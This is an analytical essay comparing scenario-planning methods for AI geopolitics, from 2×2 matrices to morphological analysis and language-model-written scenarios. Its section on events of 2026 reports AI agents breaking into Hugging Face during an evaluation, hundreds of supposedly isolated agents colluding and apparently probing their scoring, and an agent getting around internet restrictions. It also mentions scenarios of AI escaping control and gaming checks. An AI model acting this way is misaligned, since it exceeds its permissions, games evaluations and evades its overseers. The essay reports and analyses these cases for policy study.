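The cells in a matrix are all the same size, which suggests that every combination deserves similar attention. That is reasonable only if the axes are roughly independent, meaning that a scenario's position on one axis is little help in predicting its position on the other.

Both groups of writers concede that their axes are linked. Pavel and colleagues write that their two axes "are not fully independent". Cheaper training would let more developers build AGI and make it harder for one state to dominate, while government decisions made before AGI arrives would affect how centralized its development is. Pavel and colleagues address this by discussing the interaction within the scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman accept that China's decision to race will depend partly on how Beijing judges the other two axes, and that American policy can make catching up harder.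 In World Two, they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, so that world would probably not last long.

A small calculation with the ministry's matrix shows why this matters. Suppose that the team gives even odds to fast and slow progress, and even odds to an American and a Chinese lead. The probability of a cell is the probability of the first pole multiplied by the probability of the second *given* the first:

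P(fast and American) = P(fast) × P(American, given fast)

If the axes are independent, fast progress does not change the odds of an American lead. When each has a 50 percent chance, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Each of the other three cells also has a probability of 25 percent.

Now suppose that fast progress requires so much computing that only American firms could pay for it, which makes an American lead 90 percent likely if progress is fast. The probability of the fast American cell rises to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, which leaves 5 percent for the fast Chinese cell. Because the total probability of an American lead is still 50 percent, the slow American cell has a probability of 5 percent and the slow Chinese cell 45 percent.

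| Scenario | Independent axes | Linked axes |
|---|---|---|
| Priority Customers (fast, American) | 25% | 45% |
| Buyer's Market (slow, American) | 25% | 5% |
| Catching Up (fast, Chinese) | 25% | 5% |
| Second Best (slow, Chinese) | 25% | 45% |

Catching Up was the only scenario in which building at full scale was clearly the best option, and its probability has fallen from one in four to one in twenty. The probability of Buyer's Market has fallen just as far. If the ministry expected Buyer's Market, its expectation contradicts its own assumptions, and the team should find out whether the expectation or the assumptions are wrong. The team would not have seen this contradiction if it had treated all four scenarios as equally likely.

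With three independent axes at even odds, each of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds has a probability of 12.5 percent. Suppose each axis kept even odds overall, but superintelligence made a Chinese race 90 percent likely and copying remained independent of both. Worlds One, Three, Six and Eight would then have 22.5 percent each, and the other four only 2.5 percent each. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but dependence between the axes matters in practice because Sullivan and Feldman ask officials to think in probabilities and update them. An official who estimates each axis separately and multiplies the results could be badly wrong about every world.

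Linked axes are less of a problem for a set like RAND's, which deliberately includes unlikely futures. A cell with a probability of 5 percent may still deserve the most attention if it contains a war. But a team that gives a quarter of its pages to such a cell should do so knowingly and have a reason.

The scoring step may make the problem more common. UNDP observes that drivers with many interdependencies are often high in impact and may bring more uncertainty. A team that picks the drivers with the highest scores for impact and uncertainty will therefore tend to pick ones that are linked to other drivers, and quite possibly to each other. The problem is easy to fix before anyone writes a story. The team can assume each end of one axis in turn and ask whether that changes the odds on the other axis. If the odds change a great deal, the team can replace one axis or combine the two into a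 single line with two scenarios.

### What planners do with the axes

For *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006), van 't Klooster and van Asselt spent two years following professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, a Dutch planning body. They found that the axes did not align different perspectives in the way theorists and practitioners often suggest. Instead, three interpretations of the axes coexisted, which they call "backbone", "building scaffold" and "foundation".

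The metaphors suggest how colleagues could agree on a matrix but disagree about whether a finished story must still fit it. Someone who thinks of the axes as a backbone, which stays in the finished body, will object that The AGI Coup is in the wrong row of RAND's matrix. The objection hardly matters if the axes are a scaffold, which builders take down, because they were needed only to develop the story. The study covers one institute, so it can't show how common these misunderstandings are, but a team can avoid them by asking early whether a finished story has to match its cell.

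Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method: Grid or frames?*, find a similar division among scenario planners more widely. They argue that interpretations of the method vary significantly even within the intuitive logics school. They see advantages and drawbacks in both the grid and frames readings, and want planners to choose between them openly. They also warn that the method is harder than it looks.

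The choice affects how serious the independence problem is. If the matrix is a grid that divides up the possible futures, two nearly empty cells are a defect. If the axes are frames, or ways of looking at a situation, nobody has claimed that the cells divide up anything, and plausibility matters more than probability. The second reading is easier to defend, but it doesn't give officials the assurance they want that the four stories cover the possible futures.

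Other critics object to the content of the stories. In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) argue that the standard approach concentrates too much on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events or agents that set a change in motion. His other causes are what a thing is made of, what form it takes and what purpose it serves. The ministry's stories have the same imbalance. A developer crosses a threshold, Washington reacts and suppliers cancel, but the stories don't explain what China wants from its lead. Sullivan and Feldman's third axis covers purpose better because it concerns a state's strategy.

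FoAM adds that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. The published sets show this tendency, and many of their reference points come from the past. RAND's titles include Cold War 2 and The New '90s, and Sullivan and Feldman draw comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the contest over 5G. Familiar comparisons help readers grasp a story quickly but make it less novel. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) proposes changing the intuitive logics method so that risk assessors come to expect surprises instead of relying on probability alone.

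Most of these critics want to repair the method rather than abandon it. The matrix remains in use because it is quick, suits a mixed group, and lets anyone see the rule that generated the scenarios and object to it. Sullivan and Feldman point out that opponents in AI policy often talk past each other because they assume different futures, and that placing each argument in the matrix can reveal this. Two directors at the ministry who have argued for months about the national data center might find that they agree on what to do in each of the four cells but disagree about how fast AI will improve. The matrix can serve this purpose even if its axes are linked, because the comparison doesn't depend on how likely each cell is.

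## What different axes show and hide

A matrix can clarify an argument between two directors only if they disagree about something on its axes. If one of them thinks the ministry's main problem is an unreliable supplier, she can't place that view on a matrix whose axes are the speed of AI progress and which state leads. This is a reason to compare the axes of several scenario sets before copying any of them.

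Three sets of scenarios are already familiar: the invented ministry's matrix, RAND's eight scenarios, and Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. A fourth, *2028*, uses a single contrast. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published it in May 2026.

### Anthropic's two futures

In the future Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped most distillation, in which Chinese developers collect the outputs of American models to train their own. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the future it fears, the United States has loosened the controls or failed to close their loopholes. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

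These are normative scenarios, and Anthropic openly uses them to argue for policies. It asks for more money to enforce chip controls, action against distillation, and government support for exports of American AI. The company has a stake in all three, because the first two would hold back its Chinese competitors and the third would enlarge its market. That is a reason to check which futures the company left out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

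Anthropic's two scenarios tie a policy, the strength of controls, to a result, the length of the lead. Treating these as separate axes would give four combinations, but Anthropic describes only two: strong controls with a long lead, and weak controls with a short one. The most useful missing combination is strong controls with a short lead, because it shows how the recommended policy could fail. The paper does consider whether controls might push China to build its own chip industry, and responds with an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, but neither scenario shows strong controls failing.

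The feared future, in which the American lead is a few months, is also closer to the present than it first appears. In May 2026, Anthropic said the lead was "at least several months". Most of the harm in the scenario must therefore come from faster Chinese adoption.

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that part in the ChinAI piece *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces. He argues that if AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls bring less benefit and the risk of encouraging an independent Chinese chip industry matters more.

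One reader objects in a comment on the article that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid improvement. Electricity is indeed weak evidence about AI, which can do some of the work of its own adoption. Ding's best answer is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time still spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. None of the four scenario sets has an axis for the speed of adoption, although it could change the conclusion about chip controls.

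### Four choices compared

| Axes | What they make visible | Policies they help to test | What has no position on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress; leading state (the ministry) | The United States and China, with their developers as national assets | Building computing capacity or relying on suppliers | A supplier that withdraws for its own reasons; a third country in the lead; a joint halt |
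| Centralization; outcome (Pavel and colleagues) | The number of developers; states that lose power to companies, criminals or AI | Export controls; government control of development; treaties | The causes of each outcome; both great powers gaining at others' expense |
| Progress; ease of catching up; China's strategy (Sullivan and Feldman) | Theft, imitation, hardware bottlenecks and Beijing's choices | Export controls; research spending; spreading American systems abroad | American politics; an agreed halt; the conduct of individual firms |
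| Size of the American lead (Anthropic) | Chips, smuggling, distillation and adoption | Tighter or looser controls | Strong controls that fail; slow progress; products that mix American and Chinese AI |

Some products already mix American and Chinese AI. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If the ministry bought such a service, it would be hard to say which country's AI it was using.

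The last column lists only what the axes can't represent. Writers can still include any of it in a story, and often do.

### A contest in every cell

An axis for "who leads" has a winner at each end, so every scenario describes the result of a contest. It also shows only relative position. Suppose American developers reach some dangerous capability in June 2028 and Chinese developers reach it six months later. Now suppose a serious accident leads both governments to agree to slow down, so the dates become June and December 2030. The American lead is still six months, so an axis for the size of the lead would put both histories in the same place, though the second includes an accident, an agreement and two more years to prepare.

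Scenarios built on such an axis tend to show cooperation as something the winner can arrange. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. That is plausible, since a lead gives leverage, but its two scenarios can't test the claim because neither shows the two countries cooperating as near equals.

Sullivan and Feldman allow for a China that does not race, but the two countries then compete to spread AI abroad instead. In their World Four, Beijing sells cheap versions of American breakthroughs around the world, and Washington has to spread its own systems first.

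The belief that AI is a race can affect the advice that officials give. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first favored a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They may have already held that belief, so the exercises don't show that a choice of axes makes people aggressive. But a set of scenarios that all have a leader gives readers little reason to question the belief. Pavel and colleagues themselves warn, in the scenario where China takes drastic action, that perceptions of AGI's value could drive a conflict even if its capabilities did not justify one.

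Security planners can reply that their governments ask them about rivalry, and a defense ministry that ignored its rivals would be neglecting its job. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, deals specifically with the race. Analysts who focus on the race can still reach different conclusions about it. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

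This is a good reason to include rivalry in every scenario, but not necessarily to use it to distinguish the scenarios. If planners are confident that the United States and China will compete, the competition is a predetermined element in Wack's sense. Who wins is uncertain, so planners can still reasonably use which state leads as an axis. But the ministry found that this axis made no difference to the option of relying on suppliers.

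Officials can also organize their thinking around other dangers. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with experts from RAND and other institutions to discuss misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems gain abilities and do not depend on reaching a single milestone. Analysts who built scenarios from that discussion could include China in every one without considering who was ahead.

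### Five common omissions

Private companies build frontier AI, yet none of the four sets has an axis for their decisions. The texts cover companies better than the axes do. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Washington does not own the leading developers or choose what they build, and that some of them would like to put their largest training facilities overseas, where rules are looser and energy is cheaper. Pavel and colleagues list the relationship between governments and industry among the main influences on the future. Still, companies in RAND's eight stories and Anthropic's two mostly respond to competition or government policy. No story centers on one firm withholding a model or refusing a customer, which is the sort of decision the ministry has most reason to worry about.

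The scenario sets differ most in how they treat AI systems that act outside their instructions. In three of RAND's eight scenarios, AI malfunctions badly or escapes control. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk for governments to manage, especially in the worlds with superintelligence. In both of Anthropic's scenarios, the systems do what their owners want. *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's paper, objects that it covers the contest between the United States and China for control of AI but leaves out the contest between both countries and the systems they are building.

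Adding this danger to a scenario can change the strategic problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mathematically, then adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. With those risks included, conditions for cooperation could emerge. An analyst who leaves them out may conclude that racing is the only sensible policy because the model contains no reason to stop.

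Domestic politics gets less attention. Anthropic names political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts in the competition, but says its paper will not focus on it. Neither of its scenarios mentions that 2028 is an American presidential election year. Sullivan and Feldman want political support for safety measures to keep pace with the technology, and they imagine a new social contract in World Two, but they otherwise treat "Washington" as a single decision-maker. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage gives domestic politics a larger role, as trouble at home leads the United States to turn to protectionism and strain its alliances.

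Third countries appear in all the published sets, mostly as partners, suppliers or markets. Anthropic credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with much of the lead in chips, but doesn't describe a future in which one of those governments refuses to enforce the controls. Pavel and colleagues do warn that diverging interests could undermine allied cooperation, which their most favorable scenario for an American-led coalition depends on.

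Analysts who take another country's point of view ask different questions. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, call for a European preparedness plan and want a report to reach the European Council quickly, ideally after six months of work. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a Canadian workshop, lists the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly among its main risks. A country can decline this way whether the leader in AI is American or Chinese, so the invented ministry might learn more from an axis for how quickly its own country adopts AI.

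The hardest omission to handle is the reader's own influence. In a standard matrix, the axes cover what the decision-maker can't control, and the options cover what it can. Pavel and colleagues partly depart from this rule by using centralization as an axis, which they chose in part because American policy, such as export controls, can affect it. An official in Washington therefore has some control over that axis, while the invented ministry has almost none.

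Sullivan and Feldman say that policymakers can shape which world emerges "at least on the margins". Policymakers have far more power in Anthropic's paper, where American officials' decisions determine which of two futures arrives. The emphasis on their choices makes the paper persuasive to those officials, but it leaves little room for Chinese ingenuity, allied reluctance or bad luck. A team can avoid both extremes by asking, for each axis, who could affect the outcome and by how much.

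### The events of 2026

Three developments in the second half of 2026 offer a partial check on whether each set gave its readers a way to consider something similar beforehand. It would be unfair to fault a set merely for failing to foresee an event, because scenarios are not predictions, as The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* also stresses.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

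OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), links this pause to an agent that got around a restriction and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead links it to agents that had probed American government websites.

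On September 25, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the latter simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange is due by November.

| Set | Break-in by AI agents | Pauses by companies | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
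| The ministry | No place | No place: suppliers withdraw only when Washington changes its priorities | No place |
| Pavel and colleagues | A place in three stories about malfunction or loss of control | Partial: development halts, but through a treaty or conflict | A place in The Corked Bottle, where an accident leads to a treaty |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Partial: loss of control is a risk to manage | Partial: Washington can slow development in World Two | A place in Worlds One and Three, which discuss agreements on restraint |
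| Anthropic | No place in either scenario | No place in either scenario | Partial: engagement is a benefit of a large American lead |

RAND's set did best on the break-in, but little of that was due to its axes. The AGI Coup scenario comes with a list of assumptions, including that AI systems can collude effectively. Pavel and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming collusion on a greater scale than research had shown. In July, hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, which is evidence about that assumption, so an official who had kept the list would have known to reread the scenario. The agents were not trying to take over a government, though, and their apparent interest in the scoring system suggests a much narrower aim.

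Another partial match appears in a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In its Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls, but agents still learn to game the automated systems that check their work. A reader who dismissed Plateau because progress continued would have missed this useful warning.

The pauses fit the scenario sets least well. All four sets include governments that restrict AI, compete over it or fail to control it, but none gives a major role to a company that stops part of its own work after an accident. Anthropic had argued that a close race would push companies to release models faster and with less care. The pauses show that competition is not the only influence on developers, but they do not refute that argument. They were temporary and followed serious incidents, and the companies might have been even more careful without competition.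 The practical lesson for the ministry is to ask suppliers what would happen to its service if they paused.

The dialogue came two months after the break-in, a sequence that loosely resembles the start of The Corked Bottle. But a channel for reporting incidents is far weaker than a treaty, and the timing alone doesn't show that the incident led to the talks. The dialogue is also an early test of Anthropic's view that engagement works best from a commanding lead, since the company estimated in May that the United States did not yet have one. If the talks produce something useful, a scenario of cooperation between near equals would be worth adding to the next set.

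### Whose security

The ministry's matrix, like the published sets, measures success mainly from a government's point of view. Scholars in critical security studies, a branch of international relations, question that starting point. They ask whose security a policy protects, who decides what counts as a threat, and who bears the burden of the response. *Sharpening the Tools of Foresight Analysis and Scenario Planning* (*Alternatives*, March 2026) proposes to improve foresight methods by combining them with this field. It notes that the methods are meant to reduce future risk by informing action in the present. The field's questions are therefore relevant even to a scenario that never comes true, because it can still justify a budget or a restriction today.

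The scenario sets on AI mention people as well as states. Anthropic writes at length about surveillance and repression in China, and says that the rules for AI will help determine "whose security it protects", but it uses the suffering of Chinese citizens mainly as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. In Authoritarian Advantage, Pavel and colleagues describe widespread unemployment in the United States and conclude that it leaves the government with fewer resources to act abroad, though someone who had lost a job to automation would probably describe the problem differently.

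The ministry can apply the same questions to its table of options. It rated reliance on suppliers "good" in Second Best, the scenario in which Chinese developers lead and American firms court allied governments. The ministry's secret work is safe in that scenario, but a hospital in the same country, with less money and no special treatment from American firms, might buy a cheap Chinese system and expose its patients' records. If the team also scored the options for the hospital, Second Best might look less comfortable, and the minister would at least know that the first score reflected the ministry's interests and not the hospital's.

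## More than two dimensions: morphological and computer-searched scenarios

A two-axis matrix has too few axes for a team that wants to include its suppliers' conduct, its own country's adoption of AI and American policy. In morphological analysis, analysts instead list several factors, give each a few levels, and treat every combination as a candidate scenario until they find a reason to discard it. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s.

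The invented ministry's team might choose these five factors:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of frontier AI | Fast | Steady | Slow |
| Leading state | United States | China | Neither |
| American policy on allied access | Open | Own users first | Closed |
| Conduct of American suppliers | Normal service | Sharp price rises | Service withdrawn |
| Adoption of AI at home | Fast | Moderate | Slow |

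A combination takes one level from each row, so the table has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. The team can compare levels two at a time instead of reading 243 stories. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so 90 checks cover the table. Ten factors with three levels each would produce 59,049 combinations but need only 405 checks.

Suppose the team strikes out three pairs. If American policy is closed, American suppliers can't offer normal service or raise their prices, because they have nothing to sell. Those two pairs are logically impossible, and striking them out removes 54 combinations. The team strikes out the third pair because it judges that Washington would not bother to close access if progress were slow. This removes another nine combinations and leaves 180. If that judgment is wrong, the team has excluded nine futures by mistake, but the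 exclusion is marked in the table, where a colleague can find it and object.

Field anomaly relaxation, a variant used in defense planning, begins with the same steps. An anomaly is a combination whose parts are inconsistent with each other, and relaxation means removing it. The analysts then ask which of the remaining combinations could lead to which others, and arrange them in sequences over time.

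*Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) applies the technique to a hypothetical Australian case about how many field vehicles an army would need in 2025. A committee of experts chose three factors: superiority in firepower, the ability to negotiate, and logistics. Each could be high, medium or low, which gives 27 combinations, and the committee kept three. In one, armies are evenly matched and countries settle conflicts by negotiation. In another, offensive operations dominate. The third is low on both firepower and negotiation.

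Logistics is high in all three futures, so it doesn't distinguish them, and none of them uses a medium level. The three futures are therefore three corners of a two-by-two matrix, and the paper doesn't explain why it leaves out the other 24 of the 27 combinations.

The computer was more useful in the next stage. Abbass and colleagues simulated 1,000 versions of each future, gave each version its own list of transport tasks, and searched for the cheapest fleets that could do them. In the offensive future, most versions needed a fleet costing $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion, but one needed a fleet costing at least $3.5 billion. A planner with a single story about offensive operations would not have seen that range.

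### From 512 futures to ten

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios, which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published in *Advanced AI*. In its account of the method, the Centre says it chose the technique partly because Norwegian security planners had used it.

The staff began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, removing those that were mainly causes or consequences of others, partly to keep the factors independent. They dropped the speed at which people take up AI, and whether a leading company would cross a safety threshold that should make it pause under its own policy. Keeping the second factor might have let the set cover the company pauses of 2026.

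Each of the nine remaining factors was a yes-or-no question, which makes 512 combinations. The staff then struck out four groups.

| Combination struck out | Reason given | What also disappears |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to align advanced AI | Alignment matters less if systems are less capable | Less capable systems that still escape control |
| A US-China arms race without automated AI research | Governments would not give AI such priority without very rapid gains | A race based on a mistaken belief about AI |
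| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Plausible, but misuse matters more to policymakers | The harmless spread of open models |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without a treaty | The two can't both be true while companies lead development | Apparently, a Chinese developer far ahead |

The last strike removes every future in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead and there is no treaty. This follows from the Centre's list of factors, where a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and the American lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner's lead would not be narrow, so the front-runner must come from somewhere else, most likely China. The Centre may not have intended this, because its explanation of the strike defines a narrow lead as one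 of at least a year, the opposite of the definition in the list.

The four strikes leave 210 combinations. The staff reduced these to about ten by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to see. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on judgment, as it does in a workshop. The advantage over a workshop is that outsiders can see some of what the staff discarded.

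The British Government Office for Science also used the method, along with workshops, to build an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, according to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left a shortlist of 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The updated set, published in June 2026, has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 combinations, but the office kept many of the earlier themes and added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The office also acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely adopted. High capability could instead coexist with low adoption, which is roughly the future Ding had in mind in his reply to Anthropic.

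Researchers close to the intelligence community have also tried the approach. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), all at the US National Intelligence University, wrote *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. In Kilian's worksheet for a "morphological model" of AI futures, respondents rate how plausible each condition is and how much it would affect society and security. These ratings are easy to collect, but they don't show how one condition would change the odds of another.

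### When one event changes another

Cross-impact analysis deals with that problem. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966, and the Central Intelligence Agency took an interest within a few years. Analysts list possible events, estimate the probability of each, and then estimate how each event, if it happened, would change the probability of the others.

The ministry's forecasters have put the chance that Washington restricts allied access before the end of 2032 at 15 percent. Suppose they also see a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident first. They think a restriction would have a 35 percent chance after an accident and a 10 percent chance without one. The figures agree with the original forecast:

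(0.20 × 0.35) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15

If new evidence doubles the chance of an accident to 40 percent, the chance of a restriction rises to 20 percent.

The arithmetic also exposes mistakes. If a forecaster puts the chance of a restriction after an accident at 80 percent, accidents alone would account for a 16 percent chance of restriction. That is more than the total estimated chance of restriction, so at least one of the estimates has to change.

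However, the number of judgments grows quickly. Ten events require 90 conditional estimates, and forty require 1,560. Intelligence analysts often replace the percentages with plus and minus signs. This is faster and lets them include conditions such as public opinion, but it removes the check on their arithmetic.

### Starting from the failure

In robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND did much to develop, analysts start with a plan and look for conditions that would make it fail. They run a computer model of the plan thousands of times under different assumptions and record when the plan fails. They then look for a simple description of the conditions that lead to failure. This step is called scenario discovery because the description becomes the scenario.

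Suppose the ministry models its reliance on suppliers. It runs the model 1,000 times, varying prices, the growth of its own demand and the length of service interruptions, and counts a run as a failure if its intelligence analysts fall more than a month behind. A search program finds that 150 of the 180 failures are among the 200 runs in which interruptions last over three months and demand at least doubles every year. Those two conditions account for 83 percent of the failures (a measure called coverage), and 75 percent of the runs that meet them fail (a measure called density). The team now has the outline of a scenario in which a long interruption happens during rapid growth and prices hardly matter.

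Teams usually write their scenarios first, and may produce four good stories that miss the conditions that would ruin their plan. Scenario discovery avoids this by building the scenarios from the conditions in which the plan fails. But each scenario applies to only one plan, so the ministry would have to repeat the search to test the option of building at full scale.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has an accepted model of how spending on computing turns into AI capability, or of how capability affects a government's willingness to share it with allies. Analysts have used robust decision-making extensively for water supply, but there they have rainfall records and know the size of the reservoirs. The ministry could only guess at the equations for AI, and running them a thousand times would not make them more accurate.

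It can still model what it understands, such as its own demand and the time it needs to build a data center. It can treat the length of an interruption as an assumption and vary it without modeling the cause. Abbass and colleagues did something similar when they used a program to schedule vehicles and left international politics to the committee.

### Machines that write scenarios

Morphological and cross-impact methods usually end with a description of the future rather than the sequence of events that leads to it, a weakness Kahn would have noticed. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) make this criticism in *Polyscene* and offer a program that produces such sequences.

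Polyscene is a planning program, not a language model. An analyst writes rules for what each actor can do and when, and the program searches for every outcome the rules allow within a limited number of events. In one test, it started from the relations among six countries on January 1, 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and the scenarios included all three.

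Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2 percent of the time. But an informed analyst would also beat a random choice by starting with the most hostile pairs. Hindsight may have helped too, because the researchers published their rules after the wars. A second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, covered the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the production stops of January 2024.

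Language models can also supply the judgments. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel chose 15 factors with three levels each, then scored how strongly each level of one factor supports or hinders each level of another, from -3 to +3. Giving all 1,890 scores would exhaust most human panels. A scenario passes if every factor is at the level with the most support from the other factors.

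In the ministry's table, for example, fast progress might add 2 to the score for "own users first" and subtract 1 from the score for "open". A Chinese lead might add 1 to the first score and leave the second unchanged. The totals are then +3 and -1, so a scenario with fast progress, a Chinese lead and open access fails the test unless other factors reverse the balance.

Ross and Ross, whose paper is not peer-reviewed, kept more than 250,000 words of the panel's discussion so that others could audit it. They caution that a scenario can pass the test and still not make a coherent story. The model was instructed to make its five experts disagree, but they all drew on the same training, so they probably share blind spots that five people would not. Randomly changing the scores can show whether a scenario depends on a few of them, but not whether the scores were right.

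Evaluations of scenarios written by language models are still limited. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a model to write 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios about their own occupation, and the average score for usefulness was 3.70 out of 5. A second model rated the whole collection 3.38. It came from a different company because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. These scores are respectable, but they measure raters' impressions and don't show that the scenarios helped anyone make a better decision.

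Storytelling may also harm a model's judgment. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models the same news articles with different prompts, and their forecasts were worse when the prompt asked for a narrative. Newer models may do better, but a ministry would be wise to ask for probabilities separately from the story.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites experiments on business decisions in which help from a language model changed the breadth and depth of people's thinking without necessarily making their predictions more accurate. That is fairly encouraging for scenario work, where breadth is much of the purpose. A sensible first step would be to use a model to write an argument for each combination the team has struck out.

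### What reaches the minister

Both teams greatly simplified their large sets of AI scenarios before sharing them with outside readers. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reduces nine factors to two when it introduces its scenarios: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether development is centralized or decentralized. It presents five scenarios with two endings each, and uses names such as "Silicon Blackmail". The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios by the pace of progress alone, though it also charts each one on all six uncertainties.

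The Centre's press release, *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes further and reduces the set to a single memorable message, that significant change is coming in every scenario. But the staff had discarded futures they considered irrelevant to policy, and a future in which little changes is an obvious candidate for removal. Agreement among the remaining scenarios is therefore weak evidence for the headline.

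The longer method can seem like wasted effort if readers end up with two variables anyway. Most analysts would convince a minister more easily with one good story than with a 180-line table.

 

The table is more useful to the staff. In the ministry's original matrix, suppliers withdrew only when Washington changed its priorities. The table has nine combinations in which suppliers withdraw service even though American policy stays open and the United States leads. A long pause by a company would fit there. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, a team with the table could have found those combinations and written a new story from them within days.

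The scenarios would still not have covered the break-in by AI agents, because none of the five factors concerns whether AI systems stay under control. A computer can search every combination of factors, but only of the factors that people have listed.

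## Workshops and interviews: how participants shape the result

Teams usually draw up their list of factors in a workshop or from interviews, so the list depends heavily on who takes part. For example, on March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI wrote the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, and included notes from each discussion.

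### One day in Ottawa

About 30 people attended the workshop, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not name the participants or say how many came from each group.

The hosts then send out a background paper, so that everyone arrives with the same basic knowledge. In Ottawa, the paper also settled the structure. It used three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow (five levels), whether people can reliably control the systems (two levels) and how many developers are at the frontier (three levels). That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose five scenarios, all set in 2030:

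- **AI Stall.** Capabilities barely improve, but people and companies adopt AI widely.
- **Precarious Precipice.** AI outperforms people at many tasks, and AGI may be one breakthrough away.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower.** Only one does.
- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody controls the superintelligence.

They favored extreme futures because they thought these were more challenging and more neglected. They skipped AGI because they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They also chose only controllable versions of the less capable systems, much as the Centre for Future Generations did when it narrowed its list. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has since made that last choice look weak.

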